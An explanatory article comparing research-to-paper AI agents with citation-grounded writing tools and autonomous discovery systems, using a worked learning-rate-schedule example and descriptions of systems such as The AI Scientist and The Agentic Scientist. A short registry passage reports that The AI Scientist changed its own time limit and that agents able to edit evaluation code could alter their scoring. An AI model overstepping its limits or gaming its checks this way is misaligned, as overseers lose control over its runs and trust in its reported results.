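# Research-to-paper agents in machine learning, compared with writing tools and autonomous discovery systems

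## The steps of a machine learning project and the parts of an AI agent

A research-to-paper agent is an AI system that runs its own machine learning experiments and produces a complete manuscript. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data, and its researchers publish mostly short papers at yearly conferences. Two related kinds of system are writing tools, which help with scholarly text and citations but run no experiments, and discovery systems, which search for new results and may never produce a paper. Comparing such a system with an ordinary project is the easiest way to see what it has or hasn't done, so this section first follows a small project from beginning to end.

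### One small project

An imaginary researcher has an idea about training schedules. To train a neural network, a computer feeds it examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its errors. The learning rate sets the size of those adjustments, and the schedule is the rule for changing the learning rate during training. A common schedule briefly raises the rate, which is called the warm-up, and then lowers it along a smooth curve. The researcher wants to test whether a longer warm-up and a short increase in the rate halfway through training will help an image classifier label more unseen pictures correctly. So far the project has produced a page of notes, its first artifact. An artifact is anything a project produces besides the manuscript.

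The literature search comes next. It should find any earlier attempts at the idea, and it supplies the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. The choice of baseline matters because a weak or badly tuned one makes almost any new method look good. The output of the search is a list of papers with notes on them.

Then the researcher writes an experiment plan. Training involves chance because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes both, and a different seed gives a slightly different result, so the plan has three seeds for every schedule. It also includes one ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. This one keeps the long warm-up and drops the bump. Three schedules with three seeds each make nine runs. The plan is a useful artifact because it lets later readers see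 which tests the researcher planned before any results came in.

Coding leaves a training script and configuration files, which list the settings of each run. The runs leave logs, saved weights, result files and, when something crashes, error messages. For the analysis the researcher collects the accuracies, in percent, into a table:

| Schedule | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
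| Baseline | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| New schedule | 91.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| New schedule without the bump | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.7 |

The new schedule beats the baseline by 0.6 points. To see whether that could be luck, the researcher compares the gain with the spread across seeds. The standard deviations are 0.20 for the baseline and 0.26 for the new schedule, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.20²/3 + 0.26²/3), or about 0.19. The gain is roughly three times the standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence with three seeds. Removing the bump reduces the gain by only 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.16, so there is no real evidence that the bump does anything.

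The writing step turns the plotting script, figures and this table from the analysis into a manuscript. An accurate manuscript would report that a longer warm-up seems to help and that the bump probably doesn't matter. But the bump may well have made the idea feel new. A manuscript could state that "a schedule with a mid-training bump" gains 0.6 points, which would mislead readers into thinking the bump caused the gain even though every number was correct.

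The last step is review, which produces the reviewers' reports and the researcher's replies. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, divides the process a little differently, into eight stages in four phases (creation, writing, validation and dissemination). It treats figures and the reply to reviewers as separate stages and ends with posters, slides and videos. It also notes that the order is not strict, since a reviewer's criticism can send a project back for more experiments, and that early errors can grow from stage to stage. Suppose a typo in a configuration file gave the baseline fewer training steps than the new schedule. The logs would look clean, and the table and prose would match them, so somebody would have to open the configuration file to find the problem.

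### Language models, agents and scaffolds

An AI system that takes over these steps is built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) writes this prediction as $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$, the probability of each possible token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Since program code is also text, the same procedure can produce a training script or the introduction of a paper.

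By itself, the model only produces text, so it can write the training script for the schedule project but can't run it. With tool use, the software around the model checks the output for a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run or a query for a literature database. It carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop of this kind. In the schedule project, the first run of the script might crash because two arrays have different shapes. The software sends the error message to the model, the model corrects the script, and the next run finishes and saves an accuracy to a file.

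The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and an order of work. In each call, the model has only its weights and the text it receives, so if the result of run four is to influence run five, the scaffold has to save that result and supply it again. Some scaffolds also structure the model's work through the wording of their requests. Lu and colleagues mention common techniques such as including worked examples in the request, asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and asking it to criticise and revise its own output. Two systems with the same model can behave quite differently if their scaffolds differ, so a test result describes the combination of model and scaffold rather than the model alone.

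Machine learning is an unusually convenient field for such agents. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, chose it because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer. The agent needs a command line and some processors, whereas a chemistry agent needs a robot or a person to handle the flasks. Many failures produce error messages, the results are numbers, and repeating a run takes only computing time. The agent can also keep a detailed record. For each experiment, Lu and colleagues' system stores the script, the plan behind it, the running time, the performance measurements, the locations of the figures and the trace of any error.

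Only small runs use little compute, so in 2024 Lu and colleagues kept their experiments small. One of their starting examples trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. A run that finishes without an error may still be wrong because, as Kong and colleagues note, generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A script that silently ignored the bump setting would still complete all nine runs and produce believable accuracies. The mistake would show up in the ablation, where the schedules with and without the bump would give identical or nearly identical numbers for the same seeds.

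### How conferences review papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. The three best-known general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three review papers in broadly the same way. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) describes a double-blind process, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers write reports and give scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, summarizes the reports in a meta-review. The authors then reply, and after more discussion the area chair recommends a decision. During the reply and discussion period, NeurIPS authors may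 argue their case and report new results but may not revise the paper, while ICLR allows revisions.

ICLR's guide gives reviewers a few main questions to answer: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and whether the work adds valuable knowledge. A paper does not have to beat the best existing results. The schedule project could in principle be accepted for a careful finding about warm-up, although most reviewers would consider a 0.6-point gain on one classifier a weak result.

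Reviewers can do all of this without looking at any code. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and data in a separate file but tells reviewers they don't have to read it, and ICLR also makes reading supplementary material optional. The typing mistake in the configuration file could therefore get through review even if the reviewers are careful.

A review score means little without the name of the conference and the year. The scale that comes up most often in discussions of AI-written papers runs from 1 to 10, with 6 as "weak accept" and 7 as "accept". NeurIPS now uses a scale from 1 to 6, on which 4 is a borderline accept and 6 is the highest score. Average scores also change from year to year at the same conference. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), a tally of public review data, the average score of accepted papers was 6.43 at ICLR 2025 and 5.39 at ICLR 2026,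 while the average for all submissions fell from 5.12 to 4.21. A paper averaging 6 was therefore a little below the average accepted paper in 2025 and well above it in 2026.

The large conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions. ICLR (2026) reported 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. That total includes withdrawn papers; of the 13,763 that stayed in until a decision, about 39% were accepted. The previous year, ICLR accepted 32% of 11,603 submissions, according to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), so submissions grew by about two thirds in a year. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers, about 27%. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

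A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single theme, held alongside the main conference and run by its own organisers. The distinction matters when someone reports that an AI-written paper "passed peer review at a top conference". NeurIPS (2026) selected 102 workshops for December 2026 and typically leaves each one to advertise its own call for papers. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that a paper shown there does not count as formally published and its authors can still send it to a main conference. Workshops are also easier to get into. According to Lu and colleagues, an ICLR 2025 workshop on ideas in deep learning that had failed to work as hoped accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

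### Earlier attempts to automate research

Attempts to automate research are much older than language models. DENDRAL, a program begun in the 1960s, inferred molecular structures from chemical data, and in the 1970s the Automated Mathematician searched for interesting mathematical concepts by generating and altering small programs. Both worked within a narrow domain that their designers had defined. The Robot Scientist project, which Ross King and colleagues in Britain presented in 2004, added physical experiments. Its machine, Adam, formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast, tested them with laboratory robotics, interpreted the results and repeated the cycle. In 2009 the group reported that Adam had found new knowledge about yeast on its own, though people still wrote the journal article. SCIgen, in contrast, generated papers without doing any research. Researchers at the Massachusetts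 Institute of Technology wrote it in 2005 as a hoax to embarrass conferences that they suspected of accepting anything. The program used grammatical rules to combine random computer science jargon and added graphs and citations, and one conference accepted a SCIgen paper without review. Other people later used the program to pad their publication lists, and by early 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE had withdrawn more than 120 SCIgen papers.

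Automation in machine learning long meant searching for better settings or network designs within a space that people had defined. In August 2024, Lu and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities released the first version of The AI Scientist, which went from idea to experiments to finished manuscript for less than $15 a paper. They presented it as the first system to cover the whole process and reported that some of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. Those scores came from an automated reviewer that the same team had built using a language model.

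## Three kinds of system and how to tell them apart

Suppose the researcher with the training schedule wants to hand the project to an AI system. Many systems could take it on, several of them with names like "AI scientist", but they would return very different things. Four questions distinguish these systems better than their names do: what the person supplies, whether the system produces new evidence, what must exist for the run to count as finished, and what can check that outcome.

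New evidence here means a result that nobody had before the run, such as a measured accuracy, a proof or a pattern in a data set. It doesn't include a summary of published papers or a new plot of numbers the person already had.

A citation-grounded writing tool writes or edits scholarly text and links its statements to publications it has retrieved, but does not run experiments. A research-to-paper agent runs its own experiments and is finished when it has a complete manuscript. An autonomous discovery system searches for a new result (a program, a proof, a finding in data) and is finished when the result passes a check. The check is often a verifier, a program that scores or checks a candidate result without human judgment.

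| | Citation-grounded writing tool | Research-to-paper agent | Autonomous discovery system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person supply? | A question, a draft, or notes and results | A topic or an idea, sometimes with starting code or data | A problem or a data set, usually with a way to score answers |
| Does it produce new evidence? | No | Yes, from its own experiments | Yes, from its search or analysis |
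| What must exist at the end? | A text with its references | A complete manuscript | A result that has passed the check |
| What can check the outcome? | A comparison of each statement with the publication it cites | No single test; reviewers can read the manuscript, and can also inspect the code and logs | A verifier or, for findings in data, experts who repeat the analysis |

The last row causes the most trouble. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that carried out three psychology studies with human participants, and it presents the three resulting manuscripts as its main result. No objective test of a manuscript's quality exists, so the team used structured expert review. A research-to-paper agent can therefore finish a run with a complete paper about a worthless result. A discovery system returns nothing if all its candidates fail the check, although a bad check will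 also let worthless results through.

### One project, three results

With a writing tool, the researcher would have to run the experiments first. Given the notes and the table of accuracies, the tool could write a related-work section on earlier warm-up schedules, with a citation for each statement, and a results section that repeats the 0.6-point gain. Given only the idea, it could still write the literature review, but any accuracy it reported would be made up. It would not catch the typo that shortened the baseline's training, because it would have the table but not the configuration file.

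A research-to-paper agent could start from the idea alone. It would search the literature, write the training script, do the nine runs and return a manuscript with the code and logs. By definition, the agent's work can count as finished without finding an improvement, because "a mid-training bump makes no measurable difference" is still a good paper, though a hard one to publish. The agent's conclusion about the bump doesn't have to be correct either.

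The researcher would give a discovery system a working training script, a program that measures accuracy on unseen pictures, and a budget of computing time. The system might try 200 schedules overnight and return the best one with its score. That schedule could have a long warm-up, no bump and an odd feature that nobody would have thought of. The researcher would get no literature review and probably no explanation.

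The top score would also need checking, because it could be luck. Suppose the system runs each of the 200 schedules with one seed, and none is truly better than the baseline. If the noise is normally distributed with the baseline's standard deviation of 0.20 points, the luckiest schedule would still score about 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.55 points, above the true average. That is nearly the whole gain the researcher measured by hand. Retesting that schedule with fresh seeds and a new set of pictures would expose the fluke, but only if somebody builds that step into the check.

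### Hard cases

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that produces a whole paper as LaTeX source (the field's typesetting format) and as a PDF. It is a writing tool, although its output resembles that of a research-to-paper agent, because it takes a log of finished experiments as input, along with a summary of the idea and the conference's template and guidelines.

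Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a discovery system that searches for better training code. According to Kong and colleagues, it runs about twelve experiments an hour overnight and writes no manuscript.

Kosmos is a discovery system because its findings come from its own analysis of data, although it resembles a writing tool in taking a data set from the user and returning a report with citations. It is a borderline case because no program can confirm findings of this kind. The 79.4% accuracy that Kong and colleagues list for its claims comes from an audit.

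*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that starts from accepted conference papers, tries to beat their results and writes new papers about what it finds. It meets the definitions of both a discovery system and a research-to-paper agent. Beating a published method gives it the measurable target a discovery system needs, but its developers also compare the scores that AI reviewers gave its manuscripts with the scores of accepted papers.

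Some runs have no set end. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a field or topic and told them to make useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had written many notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts on five topics in the physical sciences and optimization. For such runs, it makes more sense to classify each product separately. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but people have to read the drafts, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months.

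Spark-to-Paper (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify because it may or may not run experiments. It consists of thirteen skills inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Each skill describes one task, such as finding references or drawing figures, and specifies the constraints, the permitted tools and the files to produce. Claude Code works out the details. Being an add-on doesn't affect its classification, because none of the four questions is about where the software runs.

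If the person supplies no measured results, the system works in Proposal Mode: it plans the paper, builds a bibliography, writes and reviews the text and draws the figures, but leaves the cells of the result tables empty. If the person supplies results, it works in Data-Aware Mode, and the numbers in the text have to match them. After finishing a full first draft, the system checks whether the available code and data allow the planned experiments. If so, it runs them, fills in the tables and revises the claims throughout the paper; otherwise, the cells stay empty.

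For the schedule project, a researcher without a training script or pictures would get a well-referenced paper with a table that lists three schedules and three seeds but no results. With the script and the pictures, the same software would fill in the table, and the abstract could no longer claim the bump. The software works as a writing tool in the first run and as a research-to-paper agent in the second. The boundary here is a matter of degree, and it makes more sense to classify the run than the product.

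One argument for writing the paper before the experiments is that the plan fixes the data sets, baselines, measures and ablations before any results come in. Qian and colleagues liken this to preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they collect data. The risk is that the system will keep the draft's story even when the results contradict it. The developers ran into a related problem they call a Self-Refutation Loop, in which experiments repeatedly contradict the original aim and the system keeps revising the same idea. Their software limits the number of attempts, writes a failure report and starts again with a new idea. This is better than forcing the idea through, but it could also mean that the finished papers are mostly the ones that worked, with the failures in reports that few people will read.

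Across eight test topics, Qian and colleagues found that 99.5% of the citations were valid. On average, a manuscript cost $8.10 and took 3.2 hours. They also planted unsupported claims in drafts. Single-pass drafting caught 14% of them, and the full set of checks and reviews caught 92%. About three quarters of the problems raised by the automated review were real. These results help assess whether a paper is honest about its sources and data, but not whether its experiments were worth doing.

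The other questions also have borderline cases. Lu and colleagues built one version of The AI Scientist that starts from a code template and a later one that needs no template. Both are research-to-paper agents, but a person who supplies a working template has already chosen the problem and much of the method. It can also be unclear whether a system has produced new evidence. A writing tool that works out a standard error from a supplied table has technically calculated something new, and Kosmos does the same kind of thing on a far larger scale. A workable test is whether the system chose and carried out an analysis that could have overturned the person's conclusion.

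### "AI scientist" and "autoresearch"

Readers cannot answer any of the four questions from the common labels. Three systems have "scientist" in their names, but The AI Scientist writes machine learning papers, Google's AI co-scientist proposes and tests hypotheses, and NVAITC AI Scientist has searched human genomes for variants linked to high blood pressure. "End-to-end" is also imprecise, since Song and colleagues use it for the step from finished results to a finished paper, while Qian and colleagues use it for the whole process from idea to paper.

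"Autoresearch" is the name of Karpathy's project and also an umbrella term. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) applies it to any public software that carries out, supports or evaluates research work with language models. Its registry, frozen on June 10, 2026, lists 139 code repositories and 101 papers. Fewer than 139 of the repositories are agents, because the list also includes benchmarks, software libraries and reading lists. The repositories cover a wide range of subjects, with names such as autoresearch-sudoku, autoresearch-genealogy and autoresearch-growth. The list of papers is just as mixed and includes one on drone inspection. Three papers, including that one, appear twice, so 98 are distinct.

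The two researchers looked for families among the repositories and found nine, which they call lineages:

| Lineage | Repositories | What its members share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed line | 19 | Karpathy's autoresearch and projects modelled on it |
| Deep research | 10 | Agents that search many sources and write reports |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | Training of agents by trial and reward |
| Multi-agent scientist | 7 | Systems that go from an idea toward a paper |
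| Clune lab | 5 | Open-ended search and self-improving agents |
| MLAgentBench | 4 | Tests of machine learning experiments, and systems derived from them |
| CAMEL-AI | 2 | A common framework for teams of agents |
| DSPy | 2 | Automatic improvement of instructions to models |
| Physical robotics | 2 | Laboratory automation |

Most research-to-paper agents in the table belong to the multi-agent scientist lineage, which includes both versions of The AI Scientist. The seed lineage mostly fits the description of a discovery system. Writing tools have no lineage of their own, and deep research agents come closest. The lineages cover only 52 of the 139 repositories, and seven of those belong to two lineages. Both versions of The AI Scientist, for example, also belong to the Clune lab lineage. Such overlap happens because a lineage can be based on copied code, shared infrastructure, intellectual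 influence or similar structure alone. Systems in the same lineage can also do different jobs.

In the registry, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin recorded how each repository accepts or rejects its results. A program decides in 48 cases, a language model in 33, and a combination of the two in 19. The remaining 39 are recorded as having no such step, but the scheme has no category for human judges, so some of them may rely on people. Where a language model is the judge, it matters whether anyone has compared its verdicts with human ones. The first version of The AI Scientist came with a benchmark of 500 conference papers for that purpose, but its successor dropped the benchmark. Language-model judges without such a comparison turned up in four lineages.

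A system should also be unable to alter its judge. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin list evaluation code that an agent can edit as a known failure, although they base this on a single repository. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a milder case in which The AI Scientist changed its own time limit. An agent with that access could presumably also change a scoring script.

They also suspected that fast experiment loops go together with narrow products that a program can score. That would fit the contrast between a discovery system and a system that writes papers, but the evidence is thin. None of the eleven repositories that report measured loops of under ten minutes makes an open-ended product, but none of the 17 repositories with open-ended products has published a measured loop time. Two of those 17 set time limits below ten minutes, which would count against the idea if limits are acceptable evidence.

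A language model filled in the record for each repository and paper, and the two researchers settled the disputed cases. When they compared a subset with the source code, they found no errors in 44 entries on the type of judge and two errors in 48 entries on lineage, which supports the numbers above. However, 83 of the repositories came from two existing reading lists, so the shares are weak evidence about research software in general. The links between papers and repositories deserve the least weight. The registry has 212 of them, but a full-text search for 29 of them found only three in which the paper mentions the repository.

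### Sorting by research stage

Another way to sort systems is by the part of a project they help with. Kong and colleagues divide a project into eight stages, from idea generation to posters and videos, which makes it easy to find tools for a particular task, such as replying to reviewers. The division also shows which stages are neglected. Most systems that cover several stages concentrate on producing results and writing them up. Far fewer include serious review or revision, and almost none go on to slides or posters.

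Systems that work at the same stage of a project can have different aims, so grouping them by stage puts unlike systems together. The survey puts AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms by generating variants and scoring them automatically, under coding and experiments, along with a system that hands research ideas to an experiment agent. It lists FunSearch, a program search that found new mathematical constructions, under turning papers into code, though FunSearch starts from a mathematical problem rather than a paper. The survey also separates tools that do the same job. OpenScholar and ScholarCopilot are both citation-grounded writing tools, but OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions from retrieved papers, is under literature review, and ScholarCopilot, which suggests citations while a person writes, is under paper writing. The AI Scientist appears both under writing and among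 the systems that span the whole process.

Kong and colleagues also divide those wide-ranging systems by design into pipelines that go through the steps in order, systems that search and improve themselves, collections of skills, and teams of agents. They point out that the strongest recent systems mix these designs. The first version of The AI Scientist is a pipeline and the second is a search system, but both stop at a manuscript. Kosmos is a pipeline like the first version, but it stops at a report of findings. A buyer of the schedule project's results would care more about what the system produces than about how it works inside.

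The stages do show the handoffs, which the four questions miss. Kong and colleagues consider an unchecked handoff the most important way for a long automated project to fail. In the schedule project, the ablation table could be correct and the abstract could still misstate the claim about the bump. A writing tool has that handoff but not the earlier ones between idea, code and runs. A discovery system may have only one handoff, from a candidate to its verifier, which it repeats hundreds of times. A research-to-paper agent has nearly all of the handoffs, and usually only some are checked automatically.

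## How a research-to-paper agent turns an idea into a manuscript

The AI Scientist generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and then scores it with an automated reviewer. Later systems keep roughly this order and differ mainly in how they choose experiments and decide when the evidence is good enough.

### The archive of ideas

A person names an area of machine learning, and The AI Scientist builds an archive of ideas in it. In each round, the language model receives the ideas so far and proposes a batch of new ones that vary or extend them. Lu and colleagues borrowed the archive from search algorithms that keep a large and varied collection of solutions rather than only the best one. Their prompt asks the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". In the version that starts from human-written code, the model gives each of its ideas a title,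 a hypothesis and an experiment plan, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of interest, novelty and feasibility.

For the schedule project, the archive might begin with a longer warm-up. Later rounds could add the bump, then a bump whose height depends on the current error, then a warm-up for only some of the network's layers. An archive like this can grow very large while its ideas stay similar to the first one.

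The self-assigned novelty score is weak evidence, so the system also searches the literature. It sends queries to Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, and refines them for up to ten rounds. It discards ideas that look too similar to a published paper, but it can only catch overlap with papers the queries find. For example, a search for "mid-training bump" might miss work on learning-rate restarts, a technique long known to machine learning researchers that also raises the rate partway through training. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor, cites an independent evaluation from 2025 that found The AI Scientist's novelty checks weak.

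The version without a human template starts with a proposal more like the abstract of a paper, with a problem, a new method and an expected outcome. It searches the literature while it develops the proposal, which isn't tied to any existing code.

### From a fixed list of experiments to a tree

When The AI Scientist uses a template, a person supplies a working script that trains a model. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using Aider, an open-source coding assistant, to edit the script. If a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. Each run is limited to two hours. After each experiment, The AI Scientist writes notes in the style of a lab journal, which it uses for the next experiment and the paper.

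The weakness of this arrangement is that everything happens in a single sequence, so if the second experiment takes the code in a bad direction, the third may well build on it.

The template-free version has to write its first script itself, so it needs more preparation before the real experiments. It divides the work into four stages:

| Stage | Purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a basic version working | A prototype has run successfully |
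| Tuning | Find good settings | Training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two data sets |
| Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablations | Measure what each part contributes | The computing budget runs out |

Within each stage, the system uses a tree search, which keeps several versions of the project instead of only the latest. Each node is one complete attempt with its own plan, script and results. A new attempt starts from an earlier one, called its parent.

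To create a node, a language model writes a plan and code to carry it out, and the system runs the code for up to an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results, and a second model, which can interpret images, inspects the plots. The system also marks the node as buggy if a plot has a missing legend or a misleading axis. The system then chooses several nodes to continue from. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node based on its measurements, training curves and plots. The new nodes run in parallel.

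Here is a small invented tree for the schedule project, with two new nodes per round and one seed per run:

| Node | Parent | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Trains the classifier with the usual schedule | 91.2 |
| 2 | 1 | Lengthens the warm-up | 91.7 |
| 3 | 1 | Lengthens the warm-up and adds the bump | crashes |
| 4 | 3 | Repairs the crash | 91.8 |
| 5 | 2 | Doubles the warm-up again | 91.3 |

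The first round tries two changes to node 1, and one of them crashes. In the second round, the system picks two nodes to work on. One happens to be the buggy node 3, which it repairs to produce node 4. The other is node 2, the better of the working nodes. The system tries an even longer warm-up there, which produces node 5 and a worse result. At the end of the stage, a language model compares the leaves (nodes without children), which here are nodes 4 and 5. It chooses node 4, which becomes the root of the next stage, and the search drops the other branches.

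The search has recovered from a crash and a bad idea, but it has also adopted the bump for no good reason. Node 4 beat node 2 by 0.1 points, well within the noise of a single run, and node 2 wasn't a candidate at the end because it had a child. Every later version now contains the bump. The AI Scientist has two remedies. Replication nodes repeat an experiment with other seeds so that aggregation nodes can report a mean and a standard deviation, and the ablation stage would remove the bump and show that little changes. Both depend on the system choosing the right comparison and reporting it fairly.

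Lu and colleagues show an annotated tree from a real run on shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on an easy cue, such as colour, instead of the feature that matters. The root node built a set of handwritten digits whose colours hint at the answer and tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights would make the classifier depend less on colour. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, added data sets of faces and birds, and repaired an array error. The ablations varied settings such as a warm-up period and the strength of a penalty. Much of the tree is repair work and better data handling, as in most human projects. Larger trees led to higher average scores from the system's automated reviewer.

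### From notes to a manuscript

After the experiments finish, The AI Scientist fills in a blank LaTeX conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. The results section summarizes the experimental journal and includes the figures. For the related work and other citations, the system queries Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds and compares the results with the manuscript. It writes a short justification for each possible citation, which guides how the text uses the reference. The template-based version also edits the whole paper several times and tries up to five times to fix errors that stop the LaTeX from compiling.

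In the template-free version, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem before answering) writes the LaTeX and revises its own draft. A model that interprets images checks that the captions match the figures. The whole process, from idea to paper, takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

Because the text depends on the notes, a mistake in them, such as a baseline accuracy from a run that a typo cut short, can end up in the paper. The citation search can also introduce errors, because a paper may not support the sentence even if the agent gives a reason for citing it. Lu and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the common failures, along with underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and duplicated figures.

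### Coding agents and myopic hill-climbing

The AI Scientist's scaffold specifies many small steps, such as when to retry and what to plot. General coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can handle many of these steps themselves. The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, uses such agents for every step. Its scaffold mostly specifies what each agent receives, what it must produce and what counts as success.

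Agents that can run experiments for hours are also good at hill-climbing, which means making a change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. This is a sensible way to improve a program, but Lange and colleagues call it myopic when the agent looks only for the next small gain and in effect becomes a flexible tool for tuning settings. In the schedule project, such an agent might try a warm-up of 1,000 steps, then 1,200, then 1,150, and after 50 runs return a schedule that scores 92.1%. Nobody would know whether the gain came from the warm-up, the bump or luck, and the agent might never have looked for a problem outside the schedule.

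The Agentic Scientist tries to avoid this by making the agent state what it wants to test before it can touch the code.

A project begins with a task specification, which contains a starting program, an evaluation program that checks and scores each candidate, and a contract that fixes what form a candidate may take and how the evaluation works. It can also include a second evaluation program to run after the search. For the schedule project, the two evaluations could measure accuracy on different sets of pictures, so that tuning to the first set would not automatically improve the final result.

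Researchers can write the specification themselves or have agents draft it from a short description. One agent designs the experiment, another reviews the design and a third writes the programs. The scaffold then runs short tests, and another agent checks that the two evaluations use separate data. Drafting by agents works for simple tasks such as packing circles into a shape, but for larger tasks it may fail to produce programs that fit the scaffold. People prepared all five tasks in the main comparison by hand.

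Several workers then explore in parallel, each with its own folder and best program so far. They take research cycles from a shared queue until the budget runs out. A worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions at the start of each cycle, and adds its own conclusions at the end. In each cycle, two agents take turns.

The ideation agent reads the task, the earlier attempts and the record of the best program, but it is not allowed to run code. It has to produce a title, a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, an ordered plan and a rubric of conditions the attempt must meet. At least one condition has to concern a measurement and at least one the implementation. Because the agent can't run experiments, the hypothesis is recorded before anyone knows the result, and nobody has to reconstruct the intention later from a long conversation.

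The execution agent then carries out that plan. For each variant, it copies the program, edits the copy, runs the official evaluation and checks the rubric. Its instructions forbid side experiments, and every evaluation run, including failed ones, counts toward a fixed budget. The agent stops when an attempt meets all the conditions or the budget runs out.

The scaffold applies two separate gates to the outcome:

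| | Correct program with a higher score | No higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition in the rubric | The contract is complete, and the program becomes the worker's new best | The contract is complete, but the old best stays |
| Fails a condition | The contract is incomplete, but the program still becomes the new best | The contract is incomplete, and the old best stays |

The lower left cell covers programs that improve the result without testing the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the bump helps, and the rubric requires the learning rate to rise halfway through training. The agent lengthens the warm-up but leaves out the bump, and accuracy rises to 91.7%. The worker keeps the better program, and the system records the hypothesis as untested. With a single gate, the system would have to either discard a useful program or count it as support for the wrong idea.

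However, the rubric can favor positive results, depending on how the ideation agent words the measurement condition. If the condition is "accuracy rises by at least 0.3 points", a careful experiment that finds no effect will fail the contract. The same experiment would pass if the condition were "the run reports accuracy for three seeds".

When the search ends, the system picks the best correct program from all workers and tries to find out why it works. One agent compares the program's code with the starting program's and proposes baselines and ablations. Another rejects proposals that are irrelevant, impractical, or change more than one thing at a time. The system can run the rest with several seeds. It also studies the finished program without altering it, for example by analysing its logs. The writing agents then receive this evidence and must link their claims to it.

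### Results from The Agentic Scientist

Lange and colleagues tested the system on five machine learning tasks with 14 combinations of model and coding scaffold, for a total of 70 projects. The scaffolds were Claude Code, Codex, Pi and OpenCode. Each project had 20 research cycles and ended with a manuscript. Newer models generally received higher scores from the automated reviewer. With the same model, changing the scaffold made little difference, and the model companies' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, had no consistent advantage. OpenCode ranked last with GPT-5.6-Sol but first with Opus 5.

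This doesn't mean scaffolds are unimportant, because all 70 projects used The Agentic Scientist's own scaffold on top. Small differences could also be noise, since each combination had only one project per task.

The projects with better measured results also tended to receive better reviews. When projects were ranked within each task, the correlation was 0.44, and it was positive in four of the five tasks. That is mildly reassuring, but a score can leave out a lot, as two projects show. One raised balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, from 0.606 to 0.778 on real tabular data, but ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766. Another worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. It reduced the reconstruction error by between 29% and 54%, but fitting took about 40 times as long and results on a test of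 the features got worse.

A separate case study, on Doc-to-LoRA, comes closer to what the design is meant to achieve. In Doc-to-LoRA, one network reads a document and produces a small add-on for a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The method splits long documents into chunks and makes an add-on for each, but combining the add-ons can mix up the facts. The Agentic Scientist received the original paper and code and spent 40 cycles on the problem. Redesigning the network, changing the training objective and merging the add-ons without regard to the question all left accuracy at or below 51.7%. Choosing among the add-ons according to the question raised it to 90.8%, and cleaner splitting and filtering of the text raised it to 98.0%.

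The resulting paper concluded that the difficulty was in picking the right add-on, not in producing better ones. An agent that only tuned settings would have struggled to reach this conclusion, which depends on comparing whole families of ideas, including those that failed. The test was synthetic, with up to four planted facts per document, so the finding may not apply to real questions.

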